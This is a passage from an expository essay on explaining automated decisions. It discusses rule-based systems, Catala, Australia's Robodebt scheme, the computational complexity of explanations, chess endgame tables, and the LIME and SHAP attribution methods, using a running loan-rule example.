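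His new system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. A *domain model* held the causal facts that low potassium in the blood, high calcium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's own pacemaking and lead to a dangerous rhythm. *Domain principles* held general methods, such as lowering the dose if the patient has a condition that can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. An automatic programmer searched the model for conditions that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step for each that checks for the condition and reduces the dose if it is present. It recorded the principle and facts behind every step.

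When the finished program requests the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", it builds its answer from that record. The answer gives the goal of avoiding digitalis poisoning, the causal chain from low potassium to the dangerous rhythm, the fact that digitalis has the same effect, and the resulting dose reduction. If she then asks why it needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter and points out the analogy with potassium. The older program could only list its goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check sensitivity due to calcium.

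Spelling out the causes may also catch errors. The older program treated thyroid function and advanced age as factors that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout came to think this was wrong, because they tend to act by slowing the drug's removal from the body.

XPLAIN's justifications are still incomplete. For high calcium, the older program multiplied the dose by 0.75. In Swartout's sample conversation, the new program explains why it lowers the dose, but it doesn't give the amount or the reason for that amount, just as no reason is given for R2's 0.35. The method also requires someone to write the domain model, which a cardiologist can do for potassium but a bank can't do when it has only a correlation to go on.

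A legal rule is justified by the law it comes from. A caseworker applying an income limit has to show only that a valid law sets it, not that the limit does any good. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala to preserve this link between rule and law. The programmer places each piece of code beside the paragraph of law it implements, and *Catala* (2021) describes a one-to-one correspondence between the two. Its evaluation covers sections of the US tax code and French family benefits.

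Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere. Catala copies this structure through *default logic*, in which a rule holds unless an exception with higher priority applies. In this form, the bank's general rule would be to accept an applicant. An exception would be to refuse if the ratio is above 0.35 and the applicant has under 5 years in the job, and an exception to that would be to accept if there is a guarantor. The decisions are the same as before, but the guarantor rule's priority is now explicit and no longer depends on its position in a list.

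Merigoux (2022) reports that the 106 pages of legislation and regulations on French housing benefits became 7,000 lines of code. The document that interleaves the legal text and the code is 285 pages long. The whole job took one and a half to two person-months, which is very little for a national benefit, and included 50 hours in which a lawyer and a programmer wrote code side by side.

Even careful translation involves choices that the law doesn't settle. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* rewrote the same calculation because the official source code wasn't available, and identified three types of small choices that had gone unnoticed. In the loan case, rounding would be such a choice. If the applicant paid 841 a month, her ratio would be 0.3504, and R2 would refuse her. If the software first rounded the ratio to two decimals,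 it would be 0.35, and the bank would accept her. Placing the code beside the text lets a lawyer see that someone made this choice, though not always why. Catala also can't explain why a legislature chose one limit over another.

### From a trace to plain language

*CUTECat* (2024) notes that Catala programs translate into common languages such as C and Python, so an agency could run one inside its existing software. Producing an explanation that a claimant can read is a separate task. CatalaLang's *catala-explain* module builds explanations from the trace of a Catala program, but its code was last updated in January 2024, and the more active work has been elsewhere.

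One approach is to attach a sentence to each rule in advance. *XAI-LAW* (2026) does this for criminal law. When a rule contributes to a verdict, the software prints the rule's sentence with the details of the case filled in. This took 0.078 seconds on average over 30 test cases. These explanations follow the rules the program used, but a programmer can change a rule and forget to change its sentence. Swartout warned in 1981 that this makes prepared text hard to keep consistent with a program.

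Large language models can write the explanation from scratch. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 of them on seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The models usually received the rules, the request and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal in a few sentences. Arunkumar V compared 141,750 explanations with reasons computed exactly from the rules. Depending on the model, between 74% and 97% of the explanations named a reason that this computation confirmed.

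Many of these true explanations would not have helped the applicant. Suppose a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, each of which bars it from admission. The model's explanation cites only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. Depending on the model, 23% to 99% of explanations could have led to acceptance. This measure was lenient, because it counted an explanation as a success if any change to the facts it cited would have worked, even if the explanation didn't name that change.

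A rule list's trace can have the same defect without any language model. Suppose the bank adds a rule R0 at the top of its list, refusing anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and the applicant missed one last month. Her trace now has a single step, "R0 applies; refuse", and it is complete and faithful. But if she waits eleven months and applies again with the same income and debts, she is refused under R2, which was not in the trace, because she still has under 5 years in her job.

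She now has two reasons against her, each sufficient on its own: the missed payment, and the combination of no guarantor, a high ratio and a short time in the job. Arunkumar V shows that an explanation can help her only if it mentions at least one fact from each. Software can compute such an explanation for rule sets as small as the seven in the study, none of which used more than ten facts about a case, so withholding it is an institutional barrier. Cases with more than one sufficient reason may be common. Under the food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to refusal had two or more, though these are possible cases and real applicants may be distributed differently.

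Stronger models did much better, and the leading commercial ones gave useful explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the weaker models that had room to improve. Checking whether the stated reason was correct barely helped to identify bad explanations, but asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did identify them. Under the three sets of benefit rules, however, no explanation could have helped with many of the refusals, because facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough to cause them.

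An explanation can also match the agency's decision and still fail to justify it in law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, looked for such failures in 50 appeals over CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. They used a language model to turn the regulations into formal rules, and a solver to check whether the agency's stated explanation was consistent with them. The solver found violations even in explanations that seemed complete to human readers. A decision may still be correct when its explanation fails the check, because the applicant may be ineligible for a reason that the notice didn't give. The check itself can also be wrong if the model mistranslated the regulations.

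How often models mistranslate law is not well established. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for translation into Catala. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites their result that 88.8% of the code from GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid, but syntactically valid code can still compute the wrong tax. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so current ones may well do better.

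*Machina Pauliana* (2026), which models part of Dutch insolvency law, has people write the Catala code and uses a language model only to supply the inputs. These include judgments about vague legal terms, which the model bases on past court decisions. The trace from the inputs to the result is exact. But a crucial input may be one of the model's judgments, and the reasons the model generates for that judgment may not be what produced it.

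### Robodebt

A rule-based system can give a complete trace of a decision even when the rule has no valid justification, as an Australian welfare scheme shows. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly under-reported their income while on benefits. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the system compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency each fortnight with totals their employers had given the tax office, often for a whole year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply more detail, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

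Suppose a benefit pays 500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 in that fortnight. A man has no work and no income for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives 13 × 500 = 6,500. Then he finds a job that pays 2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns 26,000 by the end of the year. He owes nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

1. His income is 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight.
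2. That is 900 above the limit, so his benefit should have been 450 lower.
3. He was entitled to 50 a fortnight but received 500.
4. Over 13 fortnights, he owes 13 × 450 = 5,850.

The arithmetic is right, and anyone could check it in a minute. The error is the assumption that he earned 1,000 even in fortnights when he earned nothing. Australian law based the benefit on the income of each fortnight, and a yearly average is no evidence of fortnightly income unless the person earned the same amount all year. For someone on a steady wage, the same four steps would have given the correct debt.

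Many people never saw steps like these because the early letters did not explain the averaging clearly. This barrier was institutional, and a better letter would have removed it. A recipient who understood the calculation could at least have seen what to dispute. But he would still have had to disprove a debt the government had never proved, by finding payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier.

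Specialists could supply the missing reason for the tetracycline rule. When the Royal Commission looked for the legal basis of averaging, it found that government lawyers had advised against the method in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the proposal ministers approved in 2015 omitted this advice. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging, against Deanna Amato, was not valid. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

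Catala might have exposed the problem to more people, because a programmer would have had to put the division by 26 beside a paragraph of law authorizing it, and no such paragraph existed. The officials who had read the 2014 advice would not have learned anything new.

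## Whether rules are transparent by nature

Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to follow for anyone who saw it, and people tend to expect the same of rules in general. The usual argument is that a person can read each rule, and each decision comes from applying rules one after another, so a person who reads the rules that applied can supposedly understand the decision. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of both premises for trees. Each node has some meaning, and each case follows a single path from the first question to a result.

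If the argument worked, every obstacle to explaining a rule-based system would be institutional. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls the idea that rules are transparent by nature a myth. He mainly discusses rules and trees fitted to data, but most of his objections concern their form, so they also apply to rules that people wrote. Even apart from the missing reasons behind rules, a rule's text can omit a condition that mattered or include one that didn't. It can also misdescribe what the system measures, and a reader who understands each part may still not understand the whole.

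### Conditions the rule doesn't mention

If the bank's letter to the applicant quoted only R2, the two facts in the rule would be true but wouldn't be a sufficient reason for the decision. R2 applied to her only because R1 had not, so her sufficient reason also includes having no guarantor, which R2 doesn't mention.

R3 is worse, because "otherwise, accept" contains no facts. Suppose the bank uses it to accept someone with no guarantor, 3 years in the job and a ratio of 0.30. She got the loan because her ratio was low, but she could work that out only by reading R2, the rule that did not apply to her.

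Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) state in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that, in general, a rule in a list applies when its own conditions hold and every earlier rule has failed. With two earlier rules, this is easy to check by eye. But suppose 20 earlier rules have two conditions each, all 40 conditions are different, and an applicant fails all 40. One failed condition is enough to stop a rule, so there are 2^20, or just over a million, ways to choose one failed condition from each rule, and any of these choices guarantees that the list gets past all 20.

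The rule that applied can also make a fact look more important than it was. Suppose an applicant has a guarantor, a ratio of 0.30 and 3 years in the job. Her trace is "R1 applies; accept", and the guarantor might conclude that the loan depends on him, but the ratio would have been enough without him. As with the missed payment under R0, the decision can be reversed only by a change that removes every sufficient reason for it. The bank would refuse her only if she lost the guarantor and her ratio also rose above 0.35.

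The bank could avoid this by writing rules that stand alone. It would refuse anyone who has no guarantor, a ratio above 0.35 and less than 5 years in the job. It would accept anyone with a guarantor, anyone with a ratio of 0.35 or less, and anyone with 5 years or more in the job. The decisions would be the same, but the rules' order would no longer matter, and any rule that applies would be a sufficient reason by itself.

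Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, prove when an unordered set of rules has this property. A rule that applies is a sufficient reason if no rule with a different outcome could apply to the same case. If the set also contains no redundant conditions, a person can read the explanation directly from the rule.

They then tested whether common software learns such rules from data. In the sets learned by a tool called Orange, about half of all pairs of rules with different outcomes overlapped, meaning that some possible case would fall under both. For another tool, Boomer, the figure was 99%. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it adds up their votes to make more accurate predictions. These percentages count pairs of rules, not how many real cases fall under conflicting rules. Still, a reader of these sets can't assume that a single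 rule that fits a case determines its outcome.

For the loan list, the barrier is institutional, since anyone at the bank could do the rewriting in a few minutes. The kind of barrier is less clear for the rule sets that Orange learned, which averaged 175 rules. Each rule would need extra conditions to exclude the cases that competing rules cover, and the result might be too long for anyone to read.

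### Conditions that don't matter

A path through a decision tree lists every test the system made, so it has no hidden conditions, but it often includes tests that aren't needed to explain the result. For example, the function "x1 or x2" returns yes if at least one of two inputs is 1. A tree that tests x1 first returns yes immediately if x1 is 1, and otherwise tests x2. When x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the path contains both tests, but the first is unnecessary because x2 = 1 guarantees a yes whatever x1 is.

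The loan rules are the same function with three inputs, since a guarantor, a low ratio or 5 years in the job is each enough for acceptance. If a tree tests them in that order, an applicant with no guarantor, a ratio of 0.40 and 6 years in the job gets the path "no guarantor; ratio above 0.35; 5 years or more; accept", which makes her high debt ratio look like a reason for accepting her.

Testing the inputs in a different order changes which tests are redundant but doesn't remove the redundancy. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves this for an "or" of any number of inputs. Whichever input the tree tests first, a 1 makes the answer yes, and a 0 leaves an "or" of the remaining inputs. So a tree for m inputs always has a path of m tests that ends in a yes, and the last test on that path is enough to justify the answer.

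They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers. Every tree had redundant conditions, on between 11% and 80% of its paths. On the affected paths, between a quarter and a half of the conditions were redundant on average. In trees that they trained on public datasets, the average share of affected paths was 32.1% with one tool and 46.9% with another. Trees from methods that aim for the smallest possible tree also had redundant conditions, and in published examples of "optimal sparse" trees the share of affected paths was 55% to 75%. The most extreme cases were very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to determine the result.

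Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with short explanations, so they conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable. That seems too harsh, since their own software can remove the redundant conditions from a tree's decision paths. It drops each condition on a path in turn and restores it if the case could then get a different result. This took less than a third of a second per tree on average, so a bank that sends applicants the full path could easily have shortened it first.

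Deciding which of several reasons to give is harder. Audemard and colleagues use a decision tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which new shoots come from the side. For a plant with all four, its path through the tree lists all four. But fragrance and sympodial growth are enough for the tree to classify the plant as a Cattleya, and so are having one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth.

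A reader can manage two reasons, but Audemard and colleagues found that a single tree had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for one image of a handwritten digit. Some of these reasons differed in many pixels. Each is a correct explanation, but nobody could read them all, and one alone gives little idea of the rest. The researchers suggest reporting the facts that appear in every reason, such as sympodial growth, and those that appear in at least one. Software can find both sets quickly for a tree.

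### How hard explanations are to compute

How quickly software can find an explanation depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types: linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold; decision trees; and neural networks built like the one in the loan example. They assumed yes-or-no inputs and considered four questions:

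- What is the smallest number of inputs one would have to change to reverse the decision?
- Is a given set of facts a sufficient reason?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If some facts stay fixed and the others vary, how many of the possible cases does the model accept?

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
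| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Count accepted cases | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

*Polynomial* means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If the power is 2, a model twice as large takes four times as long. Computer scientists treat such problems as feasible.

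For an *NP-complete* problem, a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. If someone proposes changing three inputs, one can run the model to see whether the decision reverses, but finding three that reverse it may require trying a huge number of combinations. Most experts believe that no polynomial-time method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

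For *coNP-complete* problems, a "no" answer can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to confirm a "yes". For example, a single counterexample proves that a set of facts is not a sufficient reason, but confirming that it is one may take much longer. *Σ2p-complete* problems are probably harder still, because they involve one search inside another. To find the smallest sufficient reason, for instance, one has to rule out every counterexample for each candidate set. *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions, and experts believe these are the hardest of all.

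Linear models do well on the first three questions because one can rank their inputs. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a missed payment, 3 for having no guarantor, 2 for a short time in the job and 1 for a recent change of address, and refuses anyone with 6 or more. An applicant with all four has 11. The two largest items add up to 8, so they are enough to refuse her regardless of the other two, but no single item is enough. The ranking also gives the smallest change that would avoid a refusal. Removing the largest item would still leave her with 6, so she would have to remove two.

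A tree doesn't allow such a ranking, because the importance of a fact depends on the branch. This is why the smallest sufficient reason is harder to find for a tree than for a linear model. Izza and colleagues' method finds a reason that stops being sufficient if any fact is dropped, but there may be a shorter reason made of different facts. For the orchid, the method might stop at the reason with three facts and miss the one with two.

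The table supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain than the other two types, but doesn't show which of those two is easier. Barceló and colleagues also found that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. For example, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a further unproved conjecture holds and the weights don't have too many digits.

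Rule lists are surprisingly hard to explain. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find even one sufficient reason without superfluous facts, which is easy for trees. Part of their proof uses the fact that a rule list can encode a logic puzzle, such as finding a wedding seating plan that meets a set of constraints. Each constraint becomes a rule that rejects any plan breaking it, and a last rule accepts everything else. Determining whether this list ever accepts a plan means determining whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-complete in general, so someone could understand every rule and still not know whether any plan would be accepted.

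Combining several simple models also makes explanation harder. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each case. Ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models are as hard to explain as neural networks on all four questions. Making each model tiny doesn't help. Using fewer models helps with trees but not with linear models, where two are enough to cause the difficulty.

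Three trees with 100 paths each have at most a million combinations of paths, which a computer can go through one by one. But two linear models can together require that a total be neither above nor below a certain number, and choosing items that add up to an exact total is a classic NP-complete problem.

Bassan and colleagues also cover *Shapley values*, a widely used kind of feature attribution. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the output over every order in which the inputs could become known. If the inputs are independent, one can compute the values in polynomial time for a single tree. For a linear model that gives a yes-or-no answer, the problem is #P-complete, and it is at least as hard for ensembles.

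Even a correctly computed Shapley value may not be the information an applicant wants. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, with four yes-or-no inputs, the third input has a value of 0.083 although it belongs to no irreducible sufficient reason, while the fourth has a value of exactly 0 although it belongs to one. He considers such values misleading. They are misleading if a bank presents them as the facts that settled a case, but they measure something different, the inputs' average effects.

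These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they don't show that any particular model is hard to explain. For a model with ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,024 cases. Large models are often manageable too. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, compares this to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems that is extremely slow on some contrived examples but hardly ever in practice. He makes the same point about SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions or prove that there is none.

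Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used such a solver on 360 rule lists learned from data, the longest of which had 2,055 rules. On a laptop, the solver took less than half an hour per list to find every irreducible sufficient reason for every case in the data. So the barrier to explaining these lists was not inherent, though in theory it could be for others. An applicant without the full list and a solver couldn't have found the reasons for her case, but the organization using the list could have found them for her.

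An easy computation also doesn't guarantee an explanation that people understand. For a linear model with 10,000 inputs, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason, but that reason may contain thousands of facts. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

### Whether a variable is what its name says

So far, a phrase like "years in the job" has counted as readable because everyone knows what the words mean. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this relies too much on the words. His example is a well-known diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to interpret, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the names. The calculations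 would be the same if the names were random strings, or if the diagram were about sleep and productivity.

For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and naming them doesn't do that. Checking that a variable named "tree" in a logical model reliably tracks trees is no easier than checking that a neuron in a network does. He even sees an advantage in networks, because they make our ignorance obvious.

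Without its variable names, R2 would read "if v1 is above 0.35 and v2 is below 5, refuse". The names can also be wrong. Suppose the bank takes "years in the job" from employers' payroll records, and a hospital's new payroll software lists every nurse as having started this year. The rule list refuses some nurses who have worked there for twenty years, and its trace shows them with under 5 years in the job. The trace correctly records the number that the rule list used, but that number isn't how long the nurses have been in the job.

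In Robodebt, for example, anyone reading a rule about "fortnightly income" would have understood the words without realizing that the number was a yearly average.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far, because the number of unnamed quantities matters. If a probabilistic model needs 5 parameters where a network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If the model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. The reviewer suggested that the title should have said logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

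Another reader replied that flexible probabilistic models would generally need about as many parameters as networks. On this view, a much smaller model is possible only when people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model heavily, as in physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that there is nothing more to extract. Lending may well be an example of the latter, since repayment depends so much on illnesses and layoffs that no lender can foresee.

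Wentworth is right that a name proves nothing, but he compares a named variable with a neuron that someone already suspects of detecting trees. This leaves out the step of proposing what the neuron detects. The nurse can check "years in the job" against her employment contract, and she may notice the payroll error as soon as she reads the letter. She can't check h1 in the loan network until somebody proposes what it represents. The network's inputs also have names, so she could catch the error there too if the bank showed them to her. The advantage of rules lies in the quantities between the inputs and the decision, and it shrinks if those quantities also came from data.

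A false name is an institutional barrier by the removal test, because someone with access to the payroll records could find the error in an afternoon. The missing names inside a large network are different, because no record exists that would supply them.

### Reading the parts and grasping the whole

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton distinguishes two things people mean by a transparent model. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the result in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part, such as an input or a parameter, has its own intuitive explanation.

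A system can be simulatable or decomposable without being both. The small loan network is simulatable but not decomposable, because of h1 and h2. A list of 2,055 rules may be decomposable, with every condition in plain English, but an applicant who reaches the last rule would have to check 2,054 others first. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. Government systems can be far longer. The French income tax program, for example, has tens of thousands of lines.

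Trees stay easier to follow as they grow, at least for a single decision. Lipton observes that a tree can be very large while each path through it stays short. A balanced tree with a million possible endings needs only about 20 tests to reach any one of them. A loan applicant could easily follow her own path, even though nobody at the bank could describe the lending policy as a whole. This helps the applicant more than it helps an auditor, who has to know how the tree treats everyone.

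Real trees aren't always balanced. The largest one that Izza and colleagues report had 9,969 nodes, and one of its paths had 48 tests. Removing the redundancy cut that path to nine features, which a person can read, but it didn't make the rest of the tree easier to survey.

Understanding does not stop at a fixed number of rules, and only experiments can establish how many an ordinary reader can handle. The difficulty also depends on how the rules fit together. A list of a thousand tax rules, one for each profession, would be long but simple, because a reader could go straight to her own. Twenty rules that refer to each other's results might be much harder to follow.

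### Chess endgames

Computer chess shows that decisions can be extremely hard to understand even when they follow from readable rules. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a child can learn them in a day. When only a few pieces remain, a computer can use those rules to work out the exact result of every position.

To build an *endgame table* for chess, a computer starts from every checkmate position and works backwards. If White can move to a position where Black is checkmated, White wins in one move. If every move Black has leads to a position where White wins, Black is lost too. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no new results, and any position left over is a draw. The table gives the outcome of every position and the number of moves until the win. To play perfectly, a program looks up each available move and picks the best. The program learns nothing from past games,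 and every entry in the table follows from the rules of chess by logic alone.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built such a table for a queen against a rook. Strong players had thought the side with the queen won easily. But when the grandmaster Walter Browne played that side against the table, he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow, because the table's defensive moves were ones no human player would have chosen. Browne studied the endgame, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

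Later tables went beyond what anyone could study. In 1991, Lewis Stiller's program found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a winning capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. Most of the moves seem to make no progress.

Both premises of the transparency argument are true here. Anyone can read the rules of chess, and every move follows from them through steps that a computer can print out. People can also use the table to answer several of the kinds of questions that loan applicants ask. It provides counterfactuals, for instance that the position would be a draw if one knight stood a square to the left, and it shows why a different move would have been worse by listing Black's best replies. But nobody can say what White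 is trying to achieve on move 100.

This barrier passes the removal test for being inherent because the experts have the whole table, nothing is secret, and the best players in the world have studied it. The winning moves may follow some pattern that people could learn, as Browne partly did with the queen and rook. There may also be no description much shorter than the table, in which case the barrier comes from the task, and any system that played the endgame perfectly would be equally hard to explain.

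Rules for loans and benefits are rarely this hard to understand, because the people who wrote them usually started with an idea, such as whether an applicant can afford the payments, and chose conditions to fit it. No one had such an idea for winning Stiller's endgame before a computer solved it.

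## Explaining a neural network from its inputs and outputs

People can query an endgame table without understanding its moves, and they can do the same with a neural network by running it on a case, changing an input, running it again and comparing the scores. The best-known explanation methods for networks work this way. All are post-hoc, and none requires knowing what h1 or h2 stands for. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's scores near one case, SHAP divides one score among the inputs, and counterfactual search looks for a small change to the inputs that would reverse the decision.

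### A straight line near the applicant

A network may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* (the name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). To explain one applicant's score, the software does the following:

1. It invents a large number of applicants by changing her details at random.
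2. It runs the network on each of them.
3. It gives each a weight, which is larger the more the invented applicant resembles her.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores, with errors on the heavily weighted applicants counting most.

In symbols, LIME picks the formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the invented applicants, f(z) is the network's score, π(z) is the weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short, such as a limit on how many inputs it may use. The explanation is the list of coefficients in g. For a text, the invented cases leave out words, and for a photograph they grey out patches.

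Suppose the invented loan applicants differ only slightly from the real one in ratio and years, and none has a guarantor. In that range both h1 and h2 stay above zero, so the score is linear and LIME finds the formula exactly. Each percentage point on the ratio adds 0.08 to the score, and each year in the job subtracts 0.4. Her score is 0.3, so she can work out that nine more months in the job would be enough.

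The formula is less accurate further out. For someone with 8 years in the job it predicts −1.7, but the network gives −0.5, because h1 and h2 both reach zero at 5 years and stay there. Inventing applicants over a wider range doesn't solve this, because one straight line can't match both the fall before 5 years and the flat stretch after it. A line through the scores at 3 and 8 years falls by only 0.16 a year, and going by that line, she should wait nearly two years. Whoever runs LIME sets the width of the neighbourhood, and the applicant sees only the coefficients.

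Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a network's output might curve too sharply for any line to fit, even close to the case. They pointed out that one can measure the misfit on the invented cases and report it, which a bank could easily do. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the formula also adds uncertainty.

LIME has been more convincing as a debugging tool. In one of the original tests, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer who sees this knows not to trust the 94% figure, and small errors in LIME's coefficients would hardly change that conclusion.

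Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fitted a small decision tree instead of a line. In their example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000. The tree yields a rule that refuses jobless applicants of 25 or under who ask for more than 5,000. It would approve the same applicant if they were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if they worked as a clerk and owned a car. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these rules give the applicant thresholds, but the thresholds come from the tree and hold for the network only as far as the tree imitates it well.

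### Dividing the score

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a method game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the players and its score is the payoff.

The calculation needs something to compare the applicant with. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have her values and the others have those of a reference applicant, the *baseline*. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

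φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the effect of switching input i to the applicant's value when the inputs in S have already switched. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. So the formula averages the effect of each switch over all orders.

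Take as the baseline someone with a ratio of 0.25, 8 years in the job and a guarantor. The loan network gives this person −0.5 and the applicant 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to divide. Now switch the baseline's details to the applicant's one at a time, starting with the ratio. The score stays at −0.5, because with 8 years in the job the higher debt doesn't lift h1 above zero. Switching the years next raises h1 to 0.4 and the score to −0.1. Removing the guarantor raises h2 to 0.4 and the score to 0.3. In this order the ratio gets nothing and the other two get 0.4 each. There are five other orders:

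| Order of switching | Ratio | Years | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio, years, guarantor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ratio, guarantor, years | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Years, ratio, guarantor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Years, guarantor, ratio | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Guarantor, ratio, years | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Guarantor, years, ratio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On this account, her short time in the job is the main reason for the refusal, and counts twice as much as her debt.

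If the baseline is instead a person with a ratio of 0.25, 3 years in the job and no guarantor, the baseline score is −0.1. This person differs from the applicant only in the ratio, so the ratio gets the whole difference of 0.4 in every order, and her debt becomes the only reason.

Both baselines are sensible. The first is a customer any bank would want, and the second is the applicant herself with less debt. SHAP software normally uses a sample of past cases and averages over them. If the sample consisted of these two people, the software would assign 0.3 to the ratio, 0.2 to the years and 0.1 to the guarantor, which is a third ranking. Only the baseline changes each time, while the network, the applicant and the refusal stay the same. Someone at the bank or its software supplier chose that baseline, and a letter that lists "main reasons" normally wouldn't mention it. Naming it in the letter,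 for example with "compared with our typical approved customer", would help a good deal, because the applicant would then know what the numbers mean.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, given a definition of a missing input, only Shapley values have all three of the following attractive properties. The shares add up to the full difference in score. A missing input gets no share. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing the same difference, but it doesn't show which difference to divide.

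Exact values take a lot of computation, so in practice the software estimates them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the estimates commonly assume that the inputs vary independently. The software may therefore score some people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with twelve years in the same job, and their scores affect the real applicant's explanation.

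### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method but made refusal less likely according to another.

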